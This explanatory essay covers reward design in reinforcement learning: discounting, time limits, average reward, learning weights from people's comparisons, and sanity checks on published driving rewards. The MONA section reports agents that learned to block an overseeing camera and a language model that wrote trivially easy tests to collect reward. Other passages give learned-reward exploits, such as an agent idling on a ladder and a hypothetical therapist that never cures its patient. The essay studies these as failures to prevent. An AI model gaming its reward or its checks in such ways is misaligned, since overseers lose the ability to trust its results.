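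Yin and colleagues propose two ways to narrow the gap without raising γ. The first gives the end of the episode a nonzero value. In their example at γ = 0.99, a value just above 1 makes finishing better than cycling. The second adjusts the rewards in stored trajectories so that a higher total return always comes with a higher discounted return. They report that the second method makes several algorithms less sensitive to γ and improves results on tasks with long trajectories. Both methods change the numbers the agent learns from, so they belong with the aids to learning. The first needs particular care because a bonus for ending the episode would also reward crashing if a crash ends the episode.

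### Endings and time limits

An episode may end because the task is over, for example when the agent has reached the goal or wrecked the car. The agent should then expect no further reward. The programmer may also cut an episode short, perhaps to start again from a more useful state. In that case the task would have continued, so the agent's estimates should include the rewards that would have followed.

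In the gridworld with −1 per step, suppose the programmer stops a run after 100 steps, just as the agent moves into a cell four steps from the goal. That last move should count as −1 − 4 = −5. A program that treats the cut-off as a real ending records −1, the same value it would record for a move that reaches the goal. If the agent can't observe how many steps have passed, it also gets contradictory training targets, since the same move earlier in the run counts as −5.

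Knox's rule is to add the discounted value of the final state when a run stops before a true ending. At a true ending, that value should be 0, but a neural network may output a nonzero value. Setting γ to 0 on that last step removes the error.

Some time limits are part of the task. If a parcel is worthless after five o'clock, the task ends then and nothing later counts. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, because the best action with an hour to go may be wrong with a minute to go. A report should state whether its time limit is part of the task, because "Episodes last at most 1,000 steps" could describe either case, and the two can have different best policies.

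### Tasks that never end

Tasks such as routing internet traffic and managing warehouse stock have no natural end, so an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow forever. The usual solution is to discount future rewards. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting fails for most agents that matter.

A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Such a policy always exists when an agent can store a separate action for each state. Large problems have too many states for this, so the agent uses a neural network or another function that can represent only some policies. For example, a warehouse robot whose network can't tell two aisles apart has to turn the same way in both. If the nearest parcel is to the left in aisle A and to the right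 in aisle B, always turning left does better from A and always turning right does better from B. Neither policy is at least as good as the other from every state, so by this definition the robot has no optimal policy.

The obvious repair is to average the returns over states, which requires a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by where the robot starts, because a robot that runs for years may never see those states again. The alternative is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The discount then drops out. If the first state is a random draw from the states the policy usually visits, so is every later one, and the expected reward at each step is the same number, r̄. The weighted return is

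r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ)

Whatever γ is, the policy with the highest weighted return is the one with the highest average reward per step, r̄. Naik and colleagues recommend using r̄ as the objective. In the two-loop example, the left loop averages 0.5 per step and the right loop averages 1, so the right loop is better, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount rate. Average reward is also easy to interpret, for example as parcels delivered per hour.

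An algorithm with a discount won't necessarily maximise the average reward. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so in the two loops it goes left if γ is below 0.5.

Moving γ close to 1 helps in principle. With finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every discount factor from a critical value up to 1. This policy, called Blackwell optimal, also maximises the average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and learning becomes less stable as γ rises. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a result that for any γ below 1, there are tasks in which discounting fails to find the optimal policy.

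Average reward has a weakness too, because it ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. A robot that wrecks a shelf in its first week and then works perfectly for ever has the same average as one that never wrecks anything. Blackwell optimality would distinguish the two robots because it also compares what happens before the long run. Yin and colleagues mention an older experimental comparison by Mahadevan in which maximising discounted return produced better policies than maximising average return. Naik and colleagues argue persuasively about what the objective should be, but they leave room for a discount inside the algorithm.

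### Discounts that vary from state to state

Pitis asks whether a rational person's preferences must fit a single fixed discount rate. He imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, one high, one in the middle and one low. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

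In this example, no fixed discount factor γ gives both paths their intended values once policies that jump down later are included. From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. The reward for a step on the middle path must therefore be 70 − 80γ, so staying there forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). This equals the intended 0 only if γ = 0.875. From the high path, starting the descent at once is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. Staying there forever is therefore worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ), which equals the intended 50 only if γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, which reverses the intended order.

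Letting the discount depend on the state solves this, with 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high one. Pitis derives the general version from seven axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility in a slightly different form. The others require that the agent is indifferent between plans that lead to the same behaviour, that it doesn't change its preference between plans after taking the first step, and that the very distant future matters less and less. Together they imply

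value now = reward + Γ(s, a) × expected value of the next state

where the discount Γ may differ for each state s and action a. It may even exceed 1 on some steps, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Pitis also shows that a reward function with a fixed discount can always reproduce the value of the best policy. It may still misrank the others.

A variable discount also simplifies the handling of episode endings. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses one formula in which each transition has its own discount, from 0 to 1. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, and a discount of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward.

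A variable discount gives stakeholders a table of values, which is much harder to discuss than one number, and the time-to-10% check no longer has a single answer. The axioms show that a variable discount can be rational, but not which values a designer should use. For most tasks, it seems better to vary the discount only at endings, where its meaning is plain, unless somebody can name a preference that a fixed discount misrepresents.

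### Testing a discount against people's judgements

The simplest test uses pairs of trajectories that differ only in timing, and it requires no training run. Designers can show people a crash after one minute and the same crash after two, then ask how much worse the first one is. At γ = 0.99 with 0.1-second steps, the objective makes the first crash over 400 times as bad, and few people would agree with that.

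*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains the basis for a more precise test. Its axiom of Temporal γ-indifference turns a discount factor into a claim about gambles. To test whether a ten-minute wait has a discount factor of 0.9, offer someone a good trip and a bad trip in these combinations:

| Gamble | 53% chance | 47% chance |
|---|---|---|
| X | Wait, then the good trip | The bad trip at once |
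| Y | Wait, then the bad trip | The good trip at once |

The exact probabilities are 1/(1 + 0.9) and 0.9/(1 + 0.9). Someone whose discount factor is 0.9 is indifferent between the gambles. Someone more patient prefers X, which makes the good trip slightly more likely but later, while someone less patient prefers Y. The tester adjusts the 0.9 in both probabilities until the person is indifferent. Both gambles carry the same chance of a wait, so disliking the wait itself doesn't affect the choice.

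An answer of 0.9 for a ten-minute wait corresponds to a γ of about 0.99998 for a 0.1-second step. The tester can then repeat the question with a 20-minute wait. If the discount rate is constant, the answer should be 0.81, and an answer far from that means no single γ fits the person. The axiom comes from a theorem, which does not establish how reliably people can answer such questions.

Tannira and Bettencourt describe measured discount rates as poorly identified and only weakly predictive of behaviour outside the laboratory. The rates are hard to identify partly because a person who expects a reward to grow slowly makes the same choices as one who discounts heavily. People also tend to discount losses less steeply than gains, which Tannira and Bettencourt attribute to the dread people feel while waiting for something bad. In one of their examples, the burden of a future loss never falls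 below half its full size, while the value of a gain keeps shrinking towards zero. An RL objective applies the same γ to gains and losses, so a γ fitted to how people value later deliveries could give later crashes far too little weight.

Discount rates also tend to fall with delay, which can reverse a preference as time passes. Suppose a person gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). They prefer 10 points today to 15 tomorrow, because the 15 are worth only 7.5 to them now. But they prefer 15 points in 11 days to 10 points in ten days, by 1.25 to 0.91. So they plan to wait for the 15 points, but take the 10 when the tenth day comes. RL doesn't have to use a constant rate, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) deals with risk-sensitive RL under general discounting. But copying the reversal may be a mistake. If a passenger plans to wait for the safer route and then grows impatient,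 somebody has to decide which judgement the car should follow, and a better fit to the data won't settle it.

Groups raise the same difficulty even when each member has a constant discount. Averaging the discount weights of a stakeholder whose γ is 0.5 and one whose γ is 0.9 gives a combined weight that falls by 30% over the first step, 24% over the second and 19% over the third. A single γ would reduce the weight by the same percentage at every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a later paper in which Pitis concludes that consistently combining objectives with different time preferences requires rewards that depend on more than the current step.

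It is often easier to make time a term of the reward than to account for delay through the discount rate. Shi and Knox list trip duration as an outcome variable, and their method uses "would you rather" questions about invented trajectories. People can say whether they would pay $2 to arrive ten minutes earlier. Their answers put a price on delay without reducing the weight given to later crashes.

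### Short horizons chosen for safety

All of this assumes that looking further ahead is better if the algorithm can manage it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long horizon can be dangerous when the reward is flawed. Some exploits take several steps, and the early steps earn nothing themselves but set up the later ones. An agent that ignores later rewards has no incentive to take those early steps.

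Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval trains the agent on the reward for the current step alone, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. An overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later, so that the agent still does useful long-term work. The agent only needs to look one step ahead, as with an ideal shaping potential, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement.

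One of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and then score twice. The flaw is partly in the termination rule, which depends on a sensor that the agent can block. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera, while fully short-sighted agents did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's approval noisier, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

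The same pattern appeared in language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed the tests. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The short-sighted version earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The overseer has to base approval on a prediction of what will happen. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what happened after another model continued the task, the exploits returned. A short horizon also can't stop an exploit that takes only one step, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

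*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary RL exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no exploits, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because Heath trained that agent for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it had too little training to learn the exploit.

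A low discount factor has a similar but weaker effect, because it shrinks later rewards without removing them. At γ = 0.9, a reward 22 steps away keeps about a tenth of its value, so a large enough reward can still justify a long exploit. A fixed horizon removes all rewards beyond it, but the agent then won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring instead.

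MONA also shows why a report needs to state more than the discount factor. Heath's training program sets γ to 1, which normally means every future reward counts in full. But it then cuts the agent's experience into pieces as short as one step, so no later reward reaches the agent.

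## Setting the weights from people's comparisons

Once designers have chosen the terms of a reward function, they have to weight them. Few people can say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a crash, but most can choose between two trips, and each choice limits how much weight a crash can have relative to delay.

Suppose a driving objective subtracts 1 point for each minute and W points for each crash. A passenger accepts 10 extra minutes to cut the risk of a crash by 1 in 10,000. The safer trip loses 10 points from the delay and gains W/10,000 points from the lower risk, so the objective scores it higher only if W is above 100,000. The passenger refuses 100 extra minutes for the same reduction, so W must be below 1,000,000. If a minute is worth 33 cents, these choices imply that avoiding a crash is worth between about $33,000 and $330,000 to the passenger.

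Either answer to a question about 55 minutes would halve the remaining range. Seven questions chosen this way would narrow the range from 900,000 to about 7,000. People can answer these questions because the risk is small. If one option were a certain crash, the designer might have to ask whether the passenger would rather crash or spend an extra 300,000 minutes, about seven months, on the road.

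### Choosing the next question

Shi and Knox extend this to any number of terms. They describe each trajectory by its totals, such as minutes, dollars and crashes. If x(A) and x(B) are the lists of totals for two trajectories and w is the list of weights, a person who prefers A to B implies that

w · (x(A) − x(B)) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. The weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. Each answer adds a half-space, and the weights consistent with every answer are those that lie in all of them. Only the ratios between weights matter.

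To pick the next question, the designer computes weights in the middle of the remaining region and invents two trajectories that those weights score equally. Suppose the weights count a crash as 300,000 minutes and a dollar as 3 minutes. The designer could then ask the passenger to choose between saving 30 minutes and avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk of a crash, or between saving 30 minutes and saving $10. The boundary for either question runs through the middle of the region, so any answer removes a large part of it.

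The middle of the region has two standard definitions. The analytic centre is the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries. Shi and Knox consider it good enough for most rewards, which have few terms. When answers are very hard to get, they prefer the volumetric centre, because each question then removes more of the region.

With either centre, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ = nR/ε. R is the size of the starting region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate in the weights. For five terms with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 45, and a tolerance ten times finer adds about 17. The number of questions may be a multiple of this, since the formula leaves out a constant factor. The tolerance also has to suit the units. If a crash has a weight of 1, a minute has a weight of at most 0.00001, which is indistinguishable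 from zero at a tolerance of 0.01. Measuring time in blocks of 100,000 minutes solves the problem.

The answers can never contradict each other, because the designer only asks questions that earlier answers leave open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. Suppose the passenger's true W is 800,000, but they carelessly refuse the 55-minute delay. That answer rules out every value above 550,000. The passenger then accepts every later offer, and the estimate rises towards 550,000 but can't exceed it. A long run of answers in the same direction should make the designer suspect a mistake, and repeating a few early questions would catch some of them.

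A passenger's choices may also not fit any single W. If they would accept a 10-minute delay to avoid a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, their W is above 10,000,000, which contradicts their refusal of a 100-minute delay for a much larger reduction in risk. The procedure would never reveal this contradiction, because it treats the 10-minute question as already settled and doesn't ask it. The bound on the number of questions assumes consistent answers, and Shi and Knox report no trial with people.

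### Allowing for noisy answers

Most work on learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people make some mistakes. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the return. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 point gives 73%, and a gap of 3 points gives 95%.

If a crash counts as much as 300,000 minutes of delay and each minute is worth 0.1 points, cutting the crash risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth 3 points. The model then predicts that the passenger will accept a 10-minute delay in exchange for that cut 88% of the time, a 30-minute delay half the time and a 100-minute delay less than 0.1% of the time. A program searches for the weights that make people's answers most probable. No single answer permanently rules out any weights, so later answers can outweigh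 a mistaken one, but the designer needs more answers than if each one did.

Under the model, mistakes are likely mainly when the two returns are close. In this example, a crash that is certain to happen lowers the return by 30,000 points, so the model gives almost no chance of anyone choosing it over a ten-minute delay. If one person in 1,000 does so by clicking the wrong button, the answers to that comparison, taken alone, best fit a gap of about 7 points, and they pull the crash weight down. Designers therefore need to screen out careless answers before fitting. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) discarded the data of anyone who preferred driving a van into a sheep.

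### What people judge when they compare clips

That study examined a more basic problem, which is what a person's choice is about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people often compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. Designers usually assume that the choice depends on the *partial return*, meaning the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that it depends on *regret*, or how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When nothing happens by chance,

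regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state.

For example, two clips from the gridworld with a reward of −1 per step could both start four cells from the goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Most people would prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts, whereas the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip.

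Even when people's choices follow partial return, they can leave out information the learner needs. Choices between clips of equal length can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from one of +1 per step, because switching rewards changes both clips' sums by the same amount. Yet an agent maximizing the first reward goes to the goal, while one maximizing the second avoids it forever. Knox and colleagues found that learning under the partial return model failed catastrophically in gridworlds where episodes can end, unless they added a workaround. If each clip is a single step, the choices also carry no information about the discount factor.

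If people choose according to regret, an unlimited number of their choices is provably enough to recover a reward function with the right set of best policies. That reward function may still misrank the other policies.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. They explained the rewards as money, with $50 for a delivery, a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep, and a cost of $1 or $2 per step depending on the road surface. After screening, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the option the person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The regret model describes people's preferences better, but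 neither model predicts individual choices well.

The difference mattered most when data was scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, both models produced rewards whose best policies were nearly optimal. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. These results come from a single task whose rewards the participants had just learned. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which will be less true in areas such as insulin dosing.

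### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund and colleagues show how badly reward learning can fail when people look ahead and the learning program doesn't account for it. In their model, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The program models the choice as depending only on the rewards in the clip. If the clips are single steps from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function is the value function V plus a constant. It therefore rewards the agent just for being in a promising state.

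In the stepping-stone example from earlier, with a prize of 100 points and round trips of about 100 steps, the stepping stone has a value of about 97 and the prize about 99, measured from the state where the agent waits. An agent trained on these values as rewards collects about 97 points per step by staying on the stepping stone and only about 2 by making round trips, so it stays. The hint that led to this came from people's sensible preference for clips that ended on the way to the prize, so nobody had to add it by hand.

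Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in a 2018 study of Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded progress up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The patient starts by delaying washing for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from comparisons of therapists' transcripts would probably credit the one-minute success. The AI therapist could then repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

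Longer clips reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the reward learned from them mixes true reward with value. The regret model handles value separately, but the program must then estimate V for every candidate reward function.

### Comparing whole trajectories from one start

The confusion arises because people care partly about what lies outside the clip. If both trajectories start in the same state and end in a terminal state, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is 0. Knox and colleagues note that the regret and partial return models then make identical predictions, as long as nothing happens by chance. Whole trajectories also differ in length, so comparing them reveals the sign of the reward per step. A preference for a four-step walk to the goal over an eight-step one rules out a reward of +1 per step.

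The ambiguity returns when outcomes depend on chance. If a car runs a red light and gets home early and unharmed, people who judge the outcome will prefer that drive to one that waited at the light, but people who judge the decision won't. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which one they do. If the designer states the odds, as in the questions about a 1-in-10,000 risk, people compare the risk as well.

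Whole trajectories are often too long to watch, so the designer shows people each trajectory's totals instead. If the list of totals leaves out an end, people may judge a listed quantity partly as a means to that end. For example, if the list includes days of lockdown but not unemployment, people may choose the shorter lockdown partly to protect jobs. The weight on lockdown then reflects both the lockdown itself and the job losses people expect from it, and will be wrong wherever lockdowns eliminate more or fewer jobs than people assumed.

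### Learning weights from imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build such comparisons into Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which learns a reward without running an agent in the environment. In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They follow a fixed series of prompts to list the objectives people might have, drop those that can't be measured from the available observations, and write a short Python function for each of the rest. They also guess the lowest and highest total each function could reach over a whole trajectory. For a pandemic, the functions might measure the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

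In the second stage, a program generates trajectories by drawing each total at random from its guessed range. From many pairs, it selects the one that the answers so far leave most uncertain. The two trajectories differ in at most two totals, to make the choice easier. A person, a language model or a formula picks the better trajectory, and the program eventually fits the weights of a weighted sum.

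Some of these trajectories are impossible, since the program draws each total independently. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) had already used imagined trajectories that ignore physical constraints, on the grounds that they serve only for comparison. This is reasonable for a weighted sum, where the rate at which one total trades off against another is the same everywhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human answers, so they did not test whether people can judge an impossible pandemic, which they leave to a future user study.

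The tests of EARS used three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a person with diabetes, and controlling vehicles on a highway. Each task had two "true" reward functions from earlier research. Both pandemic reward functions, for example, penalise a step at the strictest lockdown level as heavily as having 1% of the population critically ill. The measure of success was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two reward functions agree when ranking trajectories. The rankings covered a set of 500 trajectories from the simulators.

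One experiment generated 2,000 noisy answers from the true reward functions. EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards, and 0.90 on a traffic reward for average speed. When the program used raw observations instead of the Python functions, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07, so the scores depend heavily on the choice of terms. EARS also needed far fewer answers than a neural network that learned a reward from real trajectories, but that network also used raw observations.

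These scores may be too high. The true reward functions score real steps, so they can't directly score an imagined list of totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a stand-in that could. They used the same 500 trajectories to fit it and to calculate TAC, so the answers that trained EARS contained information from the test.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

A second experiment avoids this problem and is closer to how a designer might use EARS. A language model read a description of what the stakeholder wants, then answered the comparisons. For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write the reward function directly from the same description. Language models also wrote the descriptions, which were of two kinds. The "realistic" kind resembles what a careful stakeholder might write. The "detailed" kind spells out the trade-offs and was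 written by a model that had seen the code of the true reward. The table gives the TAC for four of the six rewards.

| True reward | Description | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness, changes of rules | Realistic | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Detailed | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: mainly health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| | Detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
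| | Detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Ignoring ties, a TAC of 0.27 means the two functions agree on about 64% of pairs, and 0.85 means about 93%. Each TAC is an average of only three runs, and the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29, so the size of the gap between the two is very uncertain.

EARS did poorly on the other two rewards. One balances traffic speed against safe distances and smooth driving. With the realistic description, EARS scored about 0 on it and the model-written reward scored 0.27. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 and the model-written reward scored 0.17. The other is a pandemic reward with an extra penalty for tightening the rules when infections are low. EARS reached only 0.32 on it, even with the detailed description. Both rewards contain penalties that apply only past some threshold,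 and a weighted sum can reproduce such penalties only if the first stage happens to produce a function of the right shape.

Describing the objective in more detail improved the model-written rewards surprisingly little. On the insulin reward for health risk, they scored 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with the detailed one. The true reward uses a curved formula for the danger of each glucose level. The detailed description mentions the curve but doesn't give the formula, so the model had to guess it.

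Because of the compute required, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the learned rewards. Their test trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, and that training did not push the agents to exploit loopholes in the learned one. A high TAC on those trajectories therefore doesn't rule out that an agent trained on the learned reward would exploit it, as the boat-race agent did in the lagoon.

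The comparison also leaves out the revision step that earlier systems relied on. In those systems, a language model writes the reward as code, engineers train an agent on it, and the model revises the code using the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the revision because it requires running the agent, so their results don't show that EARS beats the full process. Revision can make a large difference. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found that models' first attempts at rewards for small gridworld tasks mostly failed by flooding the agent with reward or misunderstanding the environment's code. Revising them using training diagnostics raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6% on one task and from 31.2% to 86.7% on another, though results varied a lot between runs.

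Those models wrote shaping rewards for tasks where success was already easy to measure, so the revisions adjusted rewards meant to help the agent learn. Without an agreed measure of success, the same loop is trial-and-error reward design with a language model in place of the engineer.

People can also use comparisons to correct an existing reward function instead of building one from nothing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this with a hand-written reward. Correcting a reward keeps whatever the designer got right, and should require people to answer fewer questions.

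In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led each of 30 people through a conversation in which they criticised an agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted. A second model then used the conversation to judge new trajectories, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflection. This method produces no weights that anyone could inspect or dispute. But the result suggests that people partly form their preferences while answering questions, so their first answers may be their least reliable. A cutting-plane method depends most on those answers, because they remove the largest parts of the region of possible weights.

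## Testing a reward function on comparisons and gambles

Weights fitted to people's choices can still be wrong, because people make mistakes and the list of terms may be incomplete. In a task like driving, nobody knows the true reward function to compare a fitted one against. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that look for particular faults. All except the check for trial and error also work on learned reward functions.

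| Check | A reward function fails if | Failure counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It contains hints about how to behave, with no good argument that they are harmless | Fault |
| Preference order | It ranks two trajectories the opposite way from everyone involved | Fault |
| Indifference point | It accepts more risk than people would | Fault |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a regular way and earn more by doing so | Fault |
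| Missing attributes | It leaves out an outcome that people care about | Fault |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned it until an agent performed well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | Its designers don't state the reward, discount factor, step length or termination rules | Warning |

A reader can look for most of these problems by reading a paper or writing to its authors. Checking preference order, indifference points and loopholes also takes some arithmetic.

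Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on RL for autonomous driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They then studied ten papers in detail, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Nine of the ten left out part of the objective, so Knox and colleagues asked the authors for the missing details.

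### Comparing a crash with a parked car

The preference-order check compares the returns of two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress, then loses 1 point for crashing, so its return is 4 − 1 = 3. A parked car earns 0, so the reward function gives the crash a higher return than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues used published reward functions to compare a parked car with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers, since collisions were impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the drive that crashed above the parked car.

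The table shows the estimated returns for six of the nine. To get them, Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, assumed that the car incurred no avoidable penalties before the crash, and used a 1 km route when a paper gave too little information to calculate the route's length.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
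| Liang and colleagues, 2018 (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2019 (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper prints −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but this appears to be a slip. Its formula gives −2,342, which is also the value that produces its later results.)

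Only the last two rewards pass. The others fail mainly because the car collects points at every step but is penalized for a crash only once. Under CIRL, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it earns back the 100-point penalty for hitting another vehicle in under two steps. Even with another 1,000 points deducted for a second in the wrong lane, it earns back the total in less than two seconds. Wang and colleagues' reward has another problem, because a parked car keeps losing points for not moving at the desired speed.

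With the discount factor CIRL used, γ = 0.9, a drive that ends in a crash after 30 seconds still scores about 600 points more than staying parked. A steady 60 points per step has a discounted value of about 600, and the crash is 300 steps away, so it has almost no weight.

Passing the check once is weak evidence, because the result can depend on where the crash happens. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 600 for a crash. On a 1 km route, a crash halfway has a return of −100, so it correctly ranks below staying parked, which has a return of 0. But a crash after 900 metres has a return of 300 and ranks above staying parked. For rewards that build up along the route, designers should therefore also test a crash just before arrival.

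The check also shows only that the order is wrong, which gives little indication of how serious the fault is. A wrong order matters more when people strongly prefer one of the trajectories, so Knox and colleagues chose a pair that people feel strongly about.

### Finding the risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank success, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still lead to far too much risk. With the earlier returns of 10, 0 and −50, for example, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked even with a 10% chance of a crash.

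The *indifference point* is the probability of success, p, at which the gamble and the parked car have equal value:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six.

Rearranging the equation gives a shortcut:

successful drives per crash = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

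The numerator is the loss from a crash compared with staying parked, and the denominator is the gain from a successful drive. In the example, 50/10 = 5 successful drives make up for one crash. If a crash is acceptable on at most one drive in 100,000, it should take 99,999 successful drives to make up for one crash, so the return for a crash must be −999,990, or about −1,000,000, instead of −50. Multiplying every return by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can be used to compare rewards that use different scales.

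Probabilities per drive are hard to compare when the drives differ in length. Knox and colleagues therefore convert them to distances:

km per collision = (successful drives per crash + 0.5) × route length in km

The 0.5 accounts for the half of the route driven before the crash. If the example's route is 1 km long, the indifference point is 5.5 km per collision.

The two rewards that passed the first check do badly on this one. Under Isele and colleagues' reward, about 5.1 successful drives make up for a crash. Each drive is a turn of about 20 metres at an intersection, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, it takes about 25 successful drives of 40 metres to make up for a crash, or 1.02 km per collision. Each reward ranks driving above staying parked for any car that averages more than the corresponding distance between crashes.

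For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Drivers aged 50 to 60 had the safest record and those aged 16 and 17 the worst. They also made a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Since the law lets sober teenagers drive but bans drunk driving, these figures put loose bounds on the risk that American society accepts. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as a drunk teenager's. LeTS-Drive, the strictest, would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say real-world standards don't fit.)

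The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Both short tasks involve intersections or bends, where there are probably more collisions per kilometre than on an average road, and the police never hear about many minor collisions. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Isele and colleagues' reward would need a crash return of about −180,000 instead of −10.1 to match the drunk teenager, who has a collision roughly every 2,000 km.

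If designers worry that such a large penalty would teach a clumsy agent never to drive, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or phasing the penalty in during training, rather than weakening the true reward.

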